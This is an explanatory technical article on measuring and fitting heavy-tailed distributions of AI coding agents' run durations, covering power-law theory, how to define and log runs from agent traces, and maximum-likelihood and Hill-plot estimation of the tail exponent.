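# Estimating heavy-tailed distributions of AI agents' task durations and failure rates

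## What a heavy tail is and why an agent's longest runs matter

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling other software or sending messages. Given a task, it works step by step until it finishes, gives up, asks a question or reaches a limit. A run is one such attempt at a task. Its duration can be measured in clock time, steps or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). The figures that follow are in clock time.

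Most agent runs are short and a few are very long. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent Claude Code, the median stretch of work between a start and a stop lasted about 45 seconds, while one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are far more common than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential curve.

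Much of the theory of heavy tails comes from work on incomes, insurance claims and city sizes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the example of American cities, towns and villages, whose average population in the 2000 census was 8,226. That figure is correct but not useful for most purposes, because a large part of the population lives in places several orders of magnitude larger. An agent's average run length can mislead in the same way.

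### Survival, quantiles and hazard

The survival function S(t) is the share of runs that last longer than t. If S(60 minutes) = 0.01, one run in a hundred lasts longer than an hour. A quantile is the duration that a given share of runs do not exceed, so the 99% quantile in this example is 60 minutes. The median is the 50% quantile.

The hazard at time t is the rate at which runs end among those still going. Formally, it is f(t)/S(t), where f is the probability density and S is the survival function. A hazard of 0.1 per minute means that roughly one in ten of the surviving runs will stop within the next minute. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains that S(t) equals e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve up to t, so either function can be calculated from the other. The same definitions apply when the event of interest is a failure, in which case the hazard is the rate of failure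 among runs that have not yet failed.

### Four shapes of tail

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard and the survival function S(t) = e^(−t/m), where m is the mean. It is memoryless, which means that how long a run has already lasted does not help predict how much longer it will last.

A power law, also called a Pareto distribution, falls far more slowly, with S(t) = c·t^(−α) for all t above some threshold u. A smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail. The hazard is α/t, so it halves whenever a run's age doubles. At α = 1.5, about 35% of the runs that reach one hour also reach two hours, and the same share of those that reach ten hours also reach twenty. Newman proves in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that power laws are the only distributions that look the same at every scale.

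Two agents whose runs both average ten minutes can differ greatly in how often a run lasts for hours, depending on the shape of the distribution. If the first agent's durations are exponential, about six runs in a million last more than two hours. If the second agent's durations follow a pure power law with α = 1.5, which must start at three minutes and twenty seconds to give the same average, about one run in 216 lasts more than two hours and about one in 9,000 lasts more than a day.

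Two other families can lie between these extremes. The Weibull distribution has S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^β), with scale s and shape β. It is the exponential when β = 1. When β < 1, the hazard falls with age and the tail is heavier than exponential, and when β > 1 the hazard rises. The lognormal distribution describes durations whose logarithm follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Such durations tend to arise when many independent factors multiply. The lognormal's survival function is S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal bends downward, but when σ is large the bend is so gentle that the two are hard to tell apart by eye.

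A tail is usually called heavy if S(t) exceeds every decaying exponential curve at arbitrarily large t, however slowly the curve decays. Power laws, lognormals and Weibulls with β below 1 all meet this definition. Some authors reserve the term for distributions with infinite variance, which among these families only power laws can have.

Anthropic's two quantiles don't determine the shape of the tail. A lognormal with σ of about 1.3 passes through both, and so does a power law that starts at the median with α of about 1.5. But the duration that one stretch in ten thousand exceeds is about 1.7 hours under the lognormal and about 3.4 hours under the power law.

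Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations, uses a different number, the tail shape ξ. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, explain that for most heavy-tailed distributions, the excesses over a threshold u approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises. Its survival function above u is (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ is now a scale parameter. For a power law, ξ = 1/α. A value of 0 gives an exponential curve, and a negative value gives a tail that stops at some maximum. Lognormals, and Weibulls with β below 1, have ξ = 0 in the limit even though they are heavy-tailed by the definition above, so long runs may still matter when ξ is zero.

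Newman, like Clauset and colleagues, writes α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the α of the survival function. Clauset and colleagues remark that the density exponent typically lies between 2 and 3, which corresponds to a survival exponent between 1 and 2. Someone who mistakes a density exponent of 2.5 for the survival exponent will conclude that the variance is finite and that the longest 1% of runs take 6% of the running time, when the variance is infinite and the share is 22%.

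### What the tail exponent implies

For a pure power law starting at u, the mean duration is αu/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or below.

Every run ends eventually, so any real sample has a finite average, even if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. But Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, repeating the measurement can give a wildly different average, because occasionally a single enormous value swamps the rest. By his formula, the largest of n values grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so at α = 1.5 someone who collects 100 times as many runs should expect the longest to be about 22 times as long. If durations were exponential, collecting 100 times as many runs would add only 4.6 times the mean duration to the longest run.

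The fraction of runs that last longer than t is p = (t/u)^(−α). For α above 1, those runs account for (t/u)^(1−α) of all running time, which equals p^(1−1/α). The table gives this share for the longest 1% of runs, and shows how much longer a run will last if it has already been going for an hour.

| Tail exponent α | Variance | Share of running time in the longest 1% | Mean time remaining after one hour | Median time remaining after one hour |
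|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (infinite mean) | infinite | tends to 100% as the sample grows | infinite | 60 minutes |
| 1.2 | infinite | 46% | 5 hours | 47 minutes |
| 1.5 | infinite | 22% | 2 hours | 35 minutes |
| 2 | infinite | 10% | 1 hour | 25 minutes |
| 3 | finite | 4.6% | 30 minutes | 16 minutes |

If run durations follow an exponential distribution, the longest 1% of runs take 5.6% of the total running time, which is more than under a power law with α = 3. This is because a pure power law starts at a minimum duration, so most of its runs have similar durations. At α = 3, its tail overtakes the exponential's only further out, and the longest 0.1% of runs take 1% of the time, against 0.8% for the exponential. A large share for the longest runs doesn't prove that durations follow a power law. Under a lognormal with σ = 2, the longest 1% of runs take 37% of the time, even though every moment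 is finite.

The figures for remaining time come from Charpentier and Flachaire's formula for the Pareto distribution, under which a run of age t has, on average, t/(α − 1) still to go. At α = 1.5, a run that has lasted one hour has an average of two more hours left, and one that has lasted five hours has ten. The mean is a poor forecast for any single run because a few very long runs raise it. At the same α, half of the runs that reach one hour stop within the next 35 minutes. Ord treats this growth of remaining time with age as a general pattern, the Lindy effect, and separates two versions that people tend to merge. The expected remaining time equals the age in one version (α = 2), while the median does in the other (α = 1), where the expected time is infinite. Ord also shows that the pattern can arise even if runs don't become harder to stop as they get older. A mixture of things, each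 with its own constant hazard, can produce it because those with high hazards drop out early.

Heavy-tailed durations have already been measured in computing. In *Exploiting Process Lifetime Distributions for Dynamic Load Balancing* (1997), Harchol-Balter and Downey measured the lifetimes, in processor time, of more than a million processes on university UNIX machines. Above one second, the lifetimes fitted a power law with α between 0.8 and 1.3, depending on the machine. An exponential curve could not fit them, although many earlier studies had assumed one. A process that had used T seconds had about an even chance of using another T. The mean lifetime was 0.4 seconds, but Harchol-Balter and Downey preferred to summarise the data by medians and the fitted exponent, because a few outliers dominated any mean or variance. They fitted the exponents by least squares, a method that Newman warns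 against for its bias, so the second digit deserves some caution. The practical conclusion does not depend on that digit. When a machine is overloaded, its old processes are the best ones to move to another machine, because they are the most likely to run long enough to justify the work of moving them.

### Why the longest runs matter for safety

An agent that works steadily takes more actions in a longer run, so a run's share of total running time roughly indicates its share of all actions. With α near 1.5, the longest 1% of runs would contain about a fifth of the agent's actions. A reviewer who reads 20 runs picked at random has an 82% chance of seeing none of these long runs.

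Long runs also make the choice of average matter. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, describes a web service whose mean request takes 100 milliseconds, while a user finds that her mean wait is one second. Both figures are right, because the operator weights every request equally and the user weights requests by the time she spends in them. Weighting agent runs by duration in the same way gives the mean total length of a run found in progress at a random moment, which equals the mean of the squared duration divided by the mean duration. For exponential durations, this is twice the ordinary mean. For a power law with α at 2 or below, it is infinite, so a dashboard could show a modest average duration even when most of the runs in progress at any moment are many times longer.

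Long runs are also the hardest for people to follow step by step. Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, though complexity is only a proxy for duration. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A Claude model made these classifications and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds.

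People may still supervise an agent during long runs. In the same study, experienced users of Claude Code let it proceed without approval more often than newcomers did (in over 40% of sessions, against roughly 20%), but they also interrupted it more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5%). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. We can't tell from the interruption rate how well watching works over several hours. Length alone also doesn't make a run harmful, since an agent may spend an hour waiting for a test suite to finish, while a two-minute run can delete a database. But the longest runs increase exposure because they can involve many consecutive actions with fewer natural points at which somebody looks. If a run's expected remaining time does grow with the time it has already run, then an early check would cover the most future activity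 in runs that have already gone on unusually long.

### Running time, human time and failure rate

Discussions of long tasks use similar names for three quantities: the duration of the agent's run, the time a skilled person would need for the same task ("human time"), and how often the agent fails.

The best-known figures on task duration measure how long tasks take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, has skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful completion times as each task's length. It then fits a curve of each agent's success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents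 are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's estimates can be much longer than the runs measured in practice. In early 2026 Anthropic compared METR's estimate for its model Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours of human time, with its own measurement of about 42 minutes for the longest one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code. It warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable. They use different units, and METR's agents work alone in a test environment, while Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it.

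Suppose a task takes a person two hours, an agent works on it for 20 minutes, and the agent fails in three attempts out of ten. Faster hardware would shorten the 20 minutes without changing the human time or the failure rate. A more persistent model might fail less often and run for longer because it no longer gives up early. A long run may be a hard task going well or an agent stuck in a loop, so a heavy tail in durations is not by itself evidence about the failure rate. Failure has its own survival function, the share of tasks of length t that the agent completes without failing. Researchers usually plot it against human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which it equals one half.

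## Deciding what counts as a run and recording its length

Agent logs are rarely divided into runs. They contain a stream of time-stamped events, such as user messages, model calls and tool results, so an analyst has to decide where each run begins and ends and which parts of the time in between to count. These choices can move the tail exponent for a single set of logs from below 1 to nearly 2.

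### Step, turn, session or task

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, collected from 43 developers. It divides the logs into three levels. A step is one call to the model plus any tool calls it produces. A request, which most other studies call a turn, lasts from a user's message to the agent's final answer. A session is a whole conversation, which may contain many requests and stay open for days.

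None of these is quite a run. A turn comes closest when the user states the whole task in one message, but people often need several. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. After roughly 46% of prompts, as classified by a language model, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed. If a developer asks for a feature and then twice asks for repairs, the log contains three turns but arguably one task. A session, on the other hand, may mix unrelated tasks. Benchmarks mostly avoid these problems because the tester sets one task per run and nobody intervenes.

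The turn is usually the better unit for questions about supervision, because it measures how long an agent works without human input. The task is better for questions about whether work gets finished and at what cost. Storing the data by step, with labels for the turn, session and task, is safest because an analyst can add steps together later but can't recover them from a total.

Even the start of a turn can be hard to find. An agent's harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools, also sends messages to the model in the user's name, such as system reminders and scheduled "heartbeats" that wake the agent. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that people wrote about 75% of the "user" messages in a collection of Claude Code sessions, but only 31% of those in sessions of OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant. Starting a new turn at every "user" message would split the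 average OpenClaw session into about eleven turns instead of three, and could break up the longest stretches of unattended work. Ignoring all automatic messages would also be wrong, since a heartbeat after hours of idleness may start a new piece of work. The log therefore needs a separate field for who or what sent each message.

Messages that arrive while the agent is working cause a similar problem. In Zhu and colleagues' data, such a message reaches the model with the next tool result and doesn't start a new request. Jellyfish's *AI Agent Autonomy* ends a turn whenever the user does something, and its data don't show whether the user was interrupting or adding a helpful comment. So if a user adds a remark halfway through an hour of work, Zhu and colleagues record one 60-minute request and Jellyfish records two turns of about 30 minutes each.

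### How long turns last in practice

Anthropic measures a turn from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout the study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. But between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, a change that the median and 95th percentile did not reveal.

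The rise doesn't show that newer models can work for longer. It was smooth across model releases, where Anthropic would have expected jumps if capability alone were responsible. Faster models and subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task in parallel) shorten turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them, and Anthropic could measure only the net effect. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that the mix of sessions changed because the user base doubled by mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

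Newer data give similar turn lengths. Using data from January to September 2026, Baumann and colleagues found a median Claude Code turn of about 20 seconds, a 90th percentile of under a minute and a half and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. The difference between Anthropic's 45 minutes and this 55 isn't good evidence of a trend. The developers in the newer data are early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository. The studies also define turns differently. A question to the user ends a turn in Anthropic's study, but Baumann and colleagues count the turn as continuing until the agent gives its response.

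*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) has the largest dataset, covering 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, during one week in June 2026. It reports a median turn of 63 seconds, a 90th percentile of 392 seconds and a mean of 396 seconds, so the mean is longer than at least 90% of the values. It also reports a 75th percentile of 7.9 model calls per turn. A single turn can't contain 7.9 calls, so the figures are probably averages over the turns in each session, which would make them hard to compare with Anthropic's.

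### Reading α from two percentiles

Published percentiles allow a quick estimate of the tail exponent without the underlying data. Suppose a share p₁ of runs last longer than t₁, and a smaller share p₂ last longer than t₂. If both durations lie in a power-law tail, then p₁/p₂ = (t₂/t₁)^α, and taking logarithms gives

α ≈ ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(t₂/t₁).

Jellyfish, which sells analytics software for software engineering teams, reports Claude Code durations of 8 minutes at the 95th percentile, 27 at the 99th and 94 at the 99.9th. The tail exponent α is ln(5%/1%)/ln(27/8), or about 1.3, between the 95th and 99th percentiles, and ln(1%/0.1%)/ln(94/27), or about 1.8, between the 99th and 99.9th.

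Under a pure power law, the two estimates of α would be equal. The second is steeper, which means the tail gets thinner further out, as it would under a lognormal, though three percentiles are too few to determine the shape. Extrapolating beyond the 99.9th percentile with α at 1.8, one run in ten thousand lasts longer than about five and a half hours, compared with about nine hours if α is 1.3.

The inputs are also less precise than they look. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and adds one to the difference between the end and the start. Subtracting that minute lowers the first reading to 1.2 and leaves the second at 1.8. Jellyfish also labels the percentiles as session durations, although it defines the measure for turns. Its separate chart for turns puts the 99.9th percentile at 70 to 100 minutes for most of the period, so the 94 minutes probably refers to turns.

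Both percentiles should come from the tail, because a power law may not hold all the way down to the median. Applied to Anthropic's median and 99.9th percentile, the formula gives an exponent of about 1.8 at the start of the three months and 1.5 at the end. That drop is a reasonable summary of how much the longest turns grew relative to the typical one, but the values are not necessarily good estimates of the tail exponent.

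The formula is most useful for comparing different measures of the same work. The table applies it to the 90th and 99th percentiles that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Measure | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | α between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session, all elapsed time | 5.9 hours | 206.5 hours | 0.65 |
| Session, with each wait for the user capped at one hour | 3.4 hours | 27.2 hours | 1.1 |
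| Request, all elapsed time | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes | 1.2 |
| Request, tool time only | 2.3 minutes | 34.4 minutes | 0.85 |
| Request, model time only | 3.7 minutes | 13.6 minutes | 1.8 |
| Request, number of tool calls | 30 | 113 | 1.7 |

The session figures are rough because only about 43 sessions lie above the 99th percentile. Still, the first row would imply an infinite mean, because people leave sessions open overnight, which has little to do with agents.

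### Whether waiting counts

Waiting for the user made up 92% of all session time in Zhu and colleagues' data. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found a similar pattern in one day of traffic from a deployed coding agent, where the median session spent only 20% of its duration running the model or tools. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted overnight. The researchers recommend that serving systems treat "waiting" as a third state besides running and finished. The same label would help anyone who measures durations.

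Analysts often apply a cut-off to long pauses. Zhu and colleagues' one-hour cap raises the session exponent from 0.65 to 1.1. Baumann and colleagues instead remove every idle period longer than two minutes from session time. Neither threshold is obviously right, and analysts can't try another if they have only the resulting total. The log should therefore keep the start and end of every wait.

Some of the time recorded for tool calls is spent waiting for people, because an agent may need permission to run a command or may use a tool to ask the user a question. Codex records both how long a tool call took from start to finish and how long the tool itself ran. Zhu and colleagues found that some 253,000 calls took 418 hours in total, while the tools themselves ran for about 342 hours. They suspect that approvals explain part of the gap. Claude Code's logs don't allow the same comparison.

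Waiting for tools is different, because the agent's task may require it. Chang and colleagues used the same instrumentation to measure ten agent applications, covering work such as coding, web browsing and automated research. In five of the ten, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. A simulated desktop accounted for over 70% of the time of an agent that operates graphical programs, and running experiments took 90% of a research agent's time. A few slow calls can account for most tool time. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute took 85% of all tool time.

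In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish found one that had lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another was a scheduled job that checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. These hours should mostly be left out when estimating how many unsupervised actions an agent takes, but included when measuring how long it keeps access to somebody's systems. A log with separate columns for model time, tool time and human waiting can serve both purposes.

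### Clock time, steps or tokens

Clock time measures how long a supervisor waits, but it depends on the equipment as well as the agent. When Chang and colleagues let a server handle four requests at once instead of one, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds. If every run slowed by the same factor, the constant c in the survival function would change but α would not. In practice, a slower server lengthens only the time the model spends generating tokens, and a three-hour test still takes three hours, so the shape of the tail can change even if the agent behaves the same way.

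Counting steps avoids this and comes closer to counting actions. But steps are unequal, since one may read a file and another may launch a job that lasts all night. The number of steps also depends on the harness. For example, Codex has a tool that can check whether an earlier command has finished, so one long wait can show up as many steps. Zhu and colleagues recorded about 61,000 timed calls to this tool.

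Tokens measure computation better, if the analyst specifies which tokens are counted. The model receives the session history again at each step, so total input tokens can grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the growth were exactly quadratic, a tail exponent of 1.6 for steps would become 0.8 for input tokens, because squaring a quantity halves its tail exponent. The effect is weaker in real use, partly because turns late in a session start with a long history and partly because agents summarise the history when it gets too long. Between the 75th and 90th percentiles of Liu and colleagues' per-turn figures, the tail exponent α is about 1.3 for model calls and 1.1 for input tokens. Output tokens also need a definition, since Liu and colleagues exclude reasoning tokens and Zhu and colleagues include them.

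### Recording how a run ended

A run's duration is hard to interpret unless the log also records why the run stopped. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user works with a coding assistant, a session ends when the assistant settles every subtask, the simulated user loses confidence and gives up, or the session reaches its turn limit. That limit is three times the number of subtasks, so it differs between tasks and the log has to store it with each run. Logs of real use also need categories for crashes, interruptions and stops to ask a question.

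The reason a run ended matters most for the longest runs. A run that reaches a limit would have lasted longer, so it enters the fit as censored, meaning that only its minimum length is known. Users also cut runs short by interrupting them. They interrupted 4.5% of turns in Baumann and colleagues' data, which is 45 times as many turns as lie above the 99.9th percentile. These interruptions are not random. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but in another 17% the user stopped Claude because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. When users stop an agent for taking too long, they cut short the long runs needed to estimate the tail.

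Crashes can shorten a run's recorded duration. The SyFI Trace Atlas, the website for Zhu and colleagues' data, defines a request as ending at the model's last output before the next request. If an agent launches a three-hour test and the computer crashes before the model can respond to the result, the recorded duration stops at the launch and omits the three hours. A harness that regularly logs that a run is still active would at least give a lower bound on the run's duration.

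Other runs never reach the dataset. Baumann and colleagues' logging tool publishes a session only when the developer commits code, so it misses sessions whose output the developer abandons entirely. If long, fruitless runs are especially likely to be abandoned, the measured tail is too thin, and no statistical method can correct it using the remaining sessions alone. Writing a record when each run starts, rather than when it ends, makes these gaps visible.

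### Which identifiers to keep

To tell whether a heavy tail comes from all runs or from a few unusual sources, an analyst needs labels for the task, the user and the model. These labels are easy to lose. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agents that work on GitHub's servers, has no model name for 25% of its sessions. Anthropic has no reliable way to group separate requests to its public API into sessions, so it could measure turn durations only in its own product.

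Every step should have a model label, since users sometimes switch models in the middle of a session. Jellyfish's data included the model, so it could separate two versions of Claude. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes, while the one for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after its release and then settled near 90. Jellyfish's data had no field for whether a person was at the keyboard or a script had started the agent, which is a serious gap because some of the longest runs are scheduled jobs.

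User labels matter because people use agents differently. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot users into five groups, whose typical consumption ranged from 23,000 to 1.1 million tokens per turn. Labels for the organisation or code repository are useful for the same reason. For example, 16% of Baumann and colleagues' sessions come from one repository. Task labels should distinguish repeated attempts at the same task from attempts at different ones, and recording the agent's software version and settings helps explain sudden changes.

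The log should label each subagent with the agent that started it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the agent delegated work to at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. If ten subagents work in parallel for six minutes, the user waits six minutes but the subagents do an hour of work in total. Without the label, the log appears to contain ten short, unrelated runs.

Researchers can keep these labels without keeping anyone's code or conversations. Zhu and colleagues replaced the names of users, projects and sessions with pseudonyms and deleted the text of messages and tool results, but kept the text's length, the token counts and the times. Because each pseudonym stays the same across the dataset, an analyst can still remove one user's runs and check whether the distribution still has a heavy tail. Liu and colleagues also used anonymised identifiers and didn't collect prompts or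 source code.

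## Fitting a power law to the longest runs

Two published percentiles give a quick estimate of α. A proper fit uses every run longer than the threshold u and also shows how uncertain the estimate is. The formulas below assume that every run ended on its own, and they need to be modified if a limit cut some runs off.

### Plotting the survival function

The first step is to rank the n durations from longest to shortest and plot them on logarithmic axes, with duration on the horizontal axis and rank divided by n on the vertical. If durations follow a power law above some point, the plot beyond that point is roughly a straight line with slope −α. The plot can also show problems that a single estimate would not, such as a sudden drop at a time limit.

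However, a straight line is weak evidence for a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Measuring the slope by least squares can also give a badly wrong exponent. In another test, they drew 10,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. A least-squares line through a histogram on logarithmic axes gave 1.39, while maximum likelihood gave 2.50. The least-squares estimate corresponds to a survival exponent of 0.39 instead of 1.5, which would imply an infinite mean for a distribution whose mean is finite.

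Bauke (2007), in *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods*, ran a similar test on 500 sets of 10,000 whole numbers, which shows that this result wasn't due to one unlucky sample. The table shows the density exponents from both tests; the true value is always 2.5.

| Method | Clauset and colleagues, one data set | Bauke, average of 500 data sets |
|---|---|---|
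| Least squares on a histogram | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| Least squares on a histogram with bins that widen | 1.19 | 2.40 |
| Least squares on the cumulative plot | 2.49 | 2.40 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Fitting a line to a log-log histogram fails because most bins far out in the tail are empty. Zero has no logarithm, so the fit leaves these bins out, and the few occupied bins make the tail look heavier than it is. Least squares also weights every bin equally, even though the logarithm of a count of one is far less certain than that of a count of a thousand.

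The cumulative plot avoids most of this bias, but neighbouring points share nearly all their data, so the usual error formula doesn't apply. In the test by Clauset and colleagues, the cumulative fit had a stated error of 0.0003 but missed the true value by more than 40 times that amount.

### Estimating α by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the α that makes the observed durations most probable. Under a power law, a run longer than u has the density αu^α/t^(α+1). Multiplying the densities of all m runs above the threshold and taking the logarithm gives m·ln α − α·Σ ln(t_i/u), plus terms that don't depend on α. This is largest when

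α = m / Σ ln(t_i/u).

If durations t above the threshold u follow a power law with tail exponent α, then ln(t/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The estimate of α is therefore one divided by the average of these logarithms. Its standard error is about α/√m, where m is the number of runs above the threshold, so adding runs shorter than u does not make the estimate more precise.

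When u is one of the observed durations, this is the Hill estimator. Statisticians often report its reciprocal, which estimates the tail shape ξ.

Suppose ten runs last longer than u = 10 minutes, with durations of 11, 12, 14, 16, 19, 23, 30, 42, 70 and 200 minutes. Dividing each by 10 and taking natural logarithms gives 0.10, 0.18, 0.34, 0.47, 0.64, 0.83, 1.10, 1.44, 1.95 and 3.00, which add up to 10.03 before rounding. The estimate of α is the number of runs divided by this sum, 10/10.03, or about 1.0, with a standard error of 0.32. The 200-minute run accounts for 30% of the sum.

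With so few runs, the simple standard error is too small. Clauset and colleagues' exact formulas for a fixed threshold show that an estimate from ten runs is on average 11% too high, with a standard deviation of 0.39 times the true α. The exact 95% confidence interval for the ten runs is 0.48 to 1.70. An α of 1 or below means an infinite mean, so we can't tell from these data whether even the mean duration is finite. The whole interval is below 2, which would imply an infinite variance, but only if the tail is a power law.

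The formula needs a small correction for durations measured in steps or whole minutes. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to whole numbers starting at 1, it returned a density exponent of 4.46 instead of 2.5. Replacing u with u − ½, where u is now the smallest whole value included in the fit, is a good approximation, which they found accurate to about 1% when u is 6 or more. If the ten durations above had been rounded to the nearest minute, the smallest included value would be 11, the formula would use 10.5, and α would be 1.05.

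### Choosing the threshold

In the example, the threshold u was given, but in practice the analyst has to choose it, and the choice can matter more than anything else in the fit. If u is too low, the fit includes ordinary runs that don't follow the tail's pattern, which biases α. If u is too high, few runs remain and the estimate becomes noisy. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the error in the average estimate grew quickly as the threshold dropped below the true one and only slowly as it rose above it, so it is safer to set the threshold slightly too high than slightly too low.

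One way to choose the threshold for the power law is to try every observed duration. For each candidate, the method discards the shorter runs, estimates the exponent α from the rest and measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted survival functions. It then keeps the threshold with the smallest distance. The distance is large if the threshold is too low, because the fit includes runs that don't follow the power law, and also if it is too high, because few runs remain and random variation makes the observed survival function uneven.

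For the ten runs with u = 10, the distance is 0.09. It occurs just before 11 minutes. Under the fitted curve, 9% of runs are shorter than this, but none of the ten are.

This method gave a threshold of about 52,000 people when applied to the populations of 19,447 American cities, towns and villages. For the 580 places that remained, the estimated survival exponent was 1.37, with a standard error of 0.08.

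The formula α/√m leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold. To include it, Clauset and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which draws n values at random from the data with replacement, chooses the threshold and estimates α again, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty, which can be very large. In data on 51 million telephone customers, the method put about 103,000 of them in the tail, with a standard deviation of 210,000.

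Clauset and colleagues left open whether the method's estimate of α approaches the true value as the data grow. Bhattacharya, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of the PLFit estimator for power-law data*, proved that it does for any continuous distribution whose tail approaches a power law. The key step is to show that the number of observations above the chosen threshold keeps growing, and that their share of the data shrinks to zero unless the tail is an exact power law beyond some point. The proof doesn't cover whole-number data such as step counts, but adding a random fraction between 0 and 1 to each value solves this.

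The proof doesn't establish how quickly the estimate improves. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018), a study of networks whose numbers of connections have power-law tails, found slow convergence in some cases. It also notes that if the tail only approaches a power law, no correct threshold exists, because the distribution deviates slightly from a power law above every value. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold. They cite theoretical work showing that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method tends to set the threshold too high and gives a less accurate α than the Hill estimator can achieve with a better threshold. For agent logs, the method is a reasonable default because it is automatic and repeatable, but the threshold it selects shouldn't be treated as the point where the tail begins.

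### Reading a Hill plot

A Hill plot shows how the estimate of α (or ξ) changes with m, the number of longest runs used. The estimate jumps around because of noise when m is small, and drifts as m grows and ordinary runs enter the fit. The analyst looks for a flat stretch in between and reads α from it.

Plotting the estimated exponent against the threshold works well in favourable cases. Bauke generated 10,000 values that followed a power law only above 5, and the plot showed both the right exponent and the change at 5. But when a tail approaches a power law slowly, the plot may have no flat stretch, and statisticians call the result a "Hill horror plot". A flat stretch can also appear by chance, because neighbouring estimates use almost the same runs and so move together. Belzile and Davison compare the plot's path to a random walk. They recommend a logarithmic scale for m, which gives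 more room to the longest runs.

In the ten-run example, the estimate stays between 0.95 and 1.00 whether the fit uses the single longest run or all ten, because the durations were invented to lie close to a perfect power law. With real data, an estimate from three runs has a standard error of more than half its value, so such a smooth plot would be suspicious.

The plot can also bend because the tail has an upper limit. Baró and Vives (2012), in *Analysis of power-law exponents by maximum-likelihood maps*, extended the Hill plot to a map with a lower cut-off on one axis, an upper cut-off on the other, and colour showing the estimated exponent. A power law appears as an area of constant colour. In a test with a million values from a power law with a known maximum, accounting for the maximum extended the range of thresholds that gave the right exponent by more than a factor of ten. An agent's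 longest runs often have such a limit, so a lower threshold alone may not be enough.

### Testing the fit by simulation

Maximum likelihood returns an α for any data, including data that look nothing like a power law. Clauset and colleagues test whether a power law is plausible by comparing the real data with artificial data that follow one.

The analyst first computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the real data and the fitted power law, then builds an artificial set of n runs. The analyst draws each run from the fitted power law with probability m/n, and otherwise picks it at random from the real runs below the threshold. A draw from the power law is u·r^(−1/α), where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The analyst fits the artificial set from scratch, with a new threshold and a new α, and records its distance from its own fit. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share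 of artificial sets that have a larger distance than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial sets are enough to make p accurate to within about 0.01.

Each artificial set needs its own fit. The real data's distance is small partly because α and u were chosen to make it small. If the artificial sets were compared with the original fit instead, their distances would be larger, and a bad model would pass too easily. Standard tables for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test have the same problem, because they assume a curve fixed in advance.

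A high p-value means only that the data are consistent with a power law. With the threshold held at 10 minutes, the ten runs give a p close to 1. But an exponential curve fitted to the same runs has a distance of 0.28 and a p of about 0.15, so it passes too. Comparing the likelihoods of the two curves is a more sensitive check. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 real data sets, and 17 passed, including the city populations with a p of 0.76. For most of those 17, a lognormal was also plausible.

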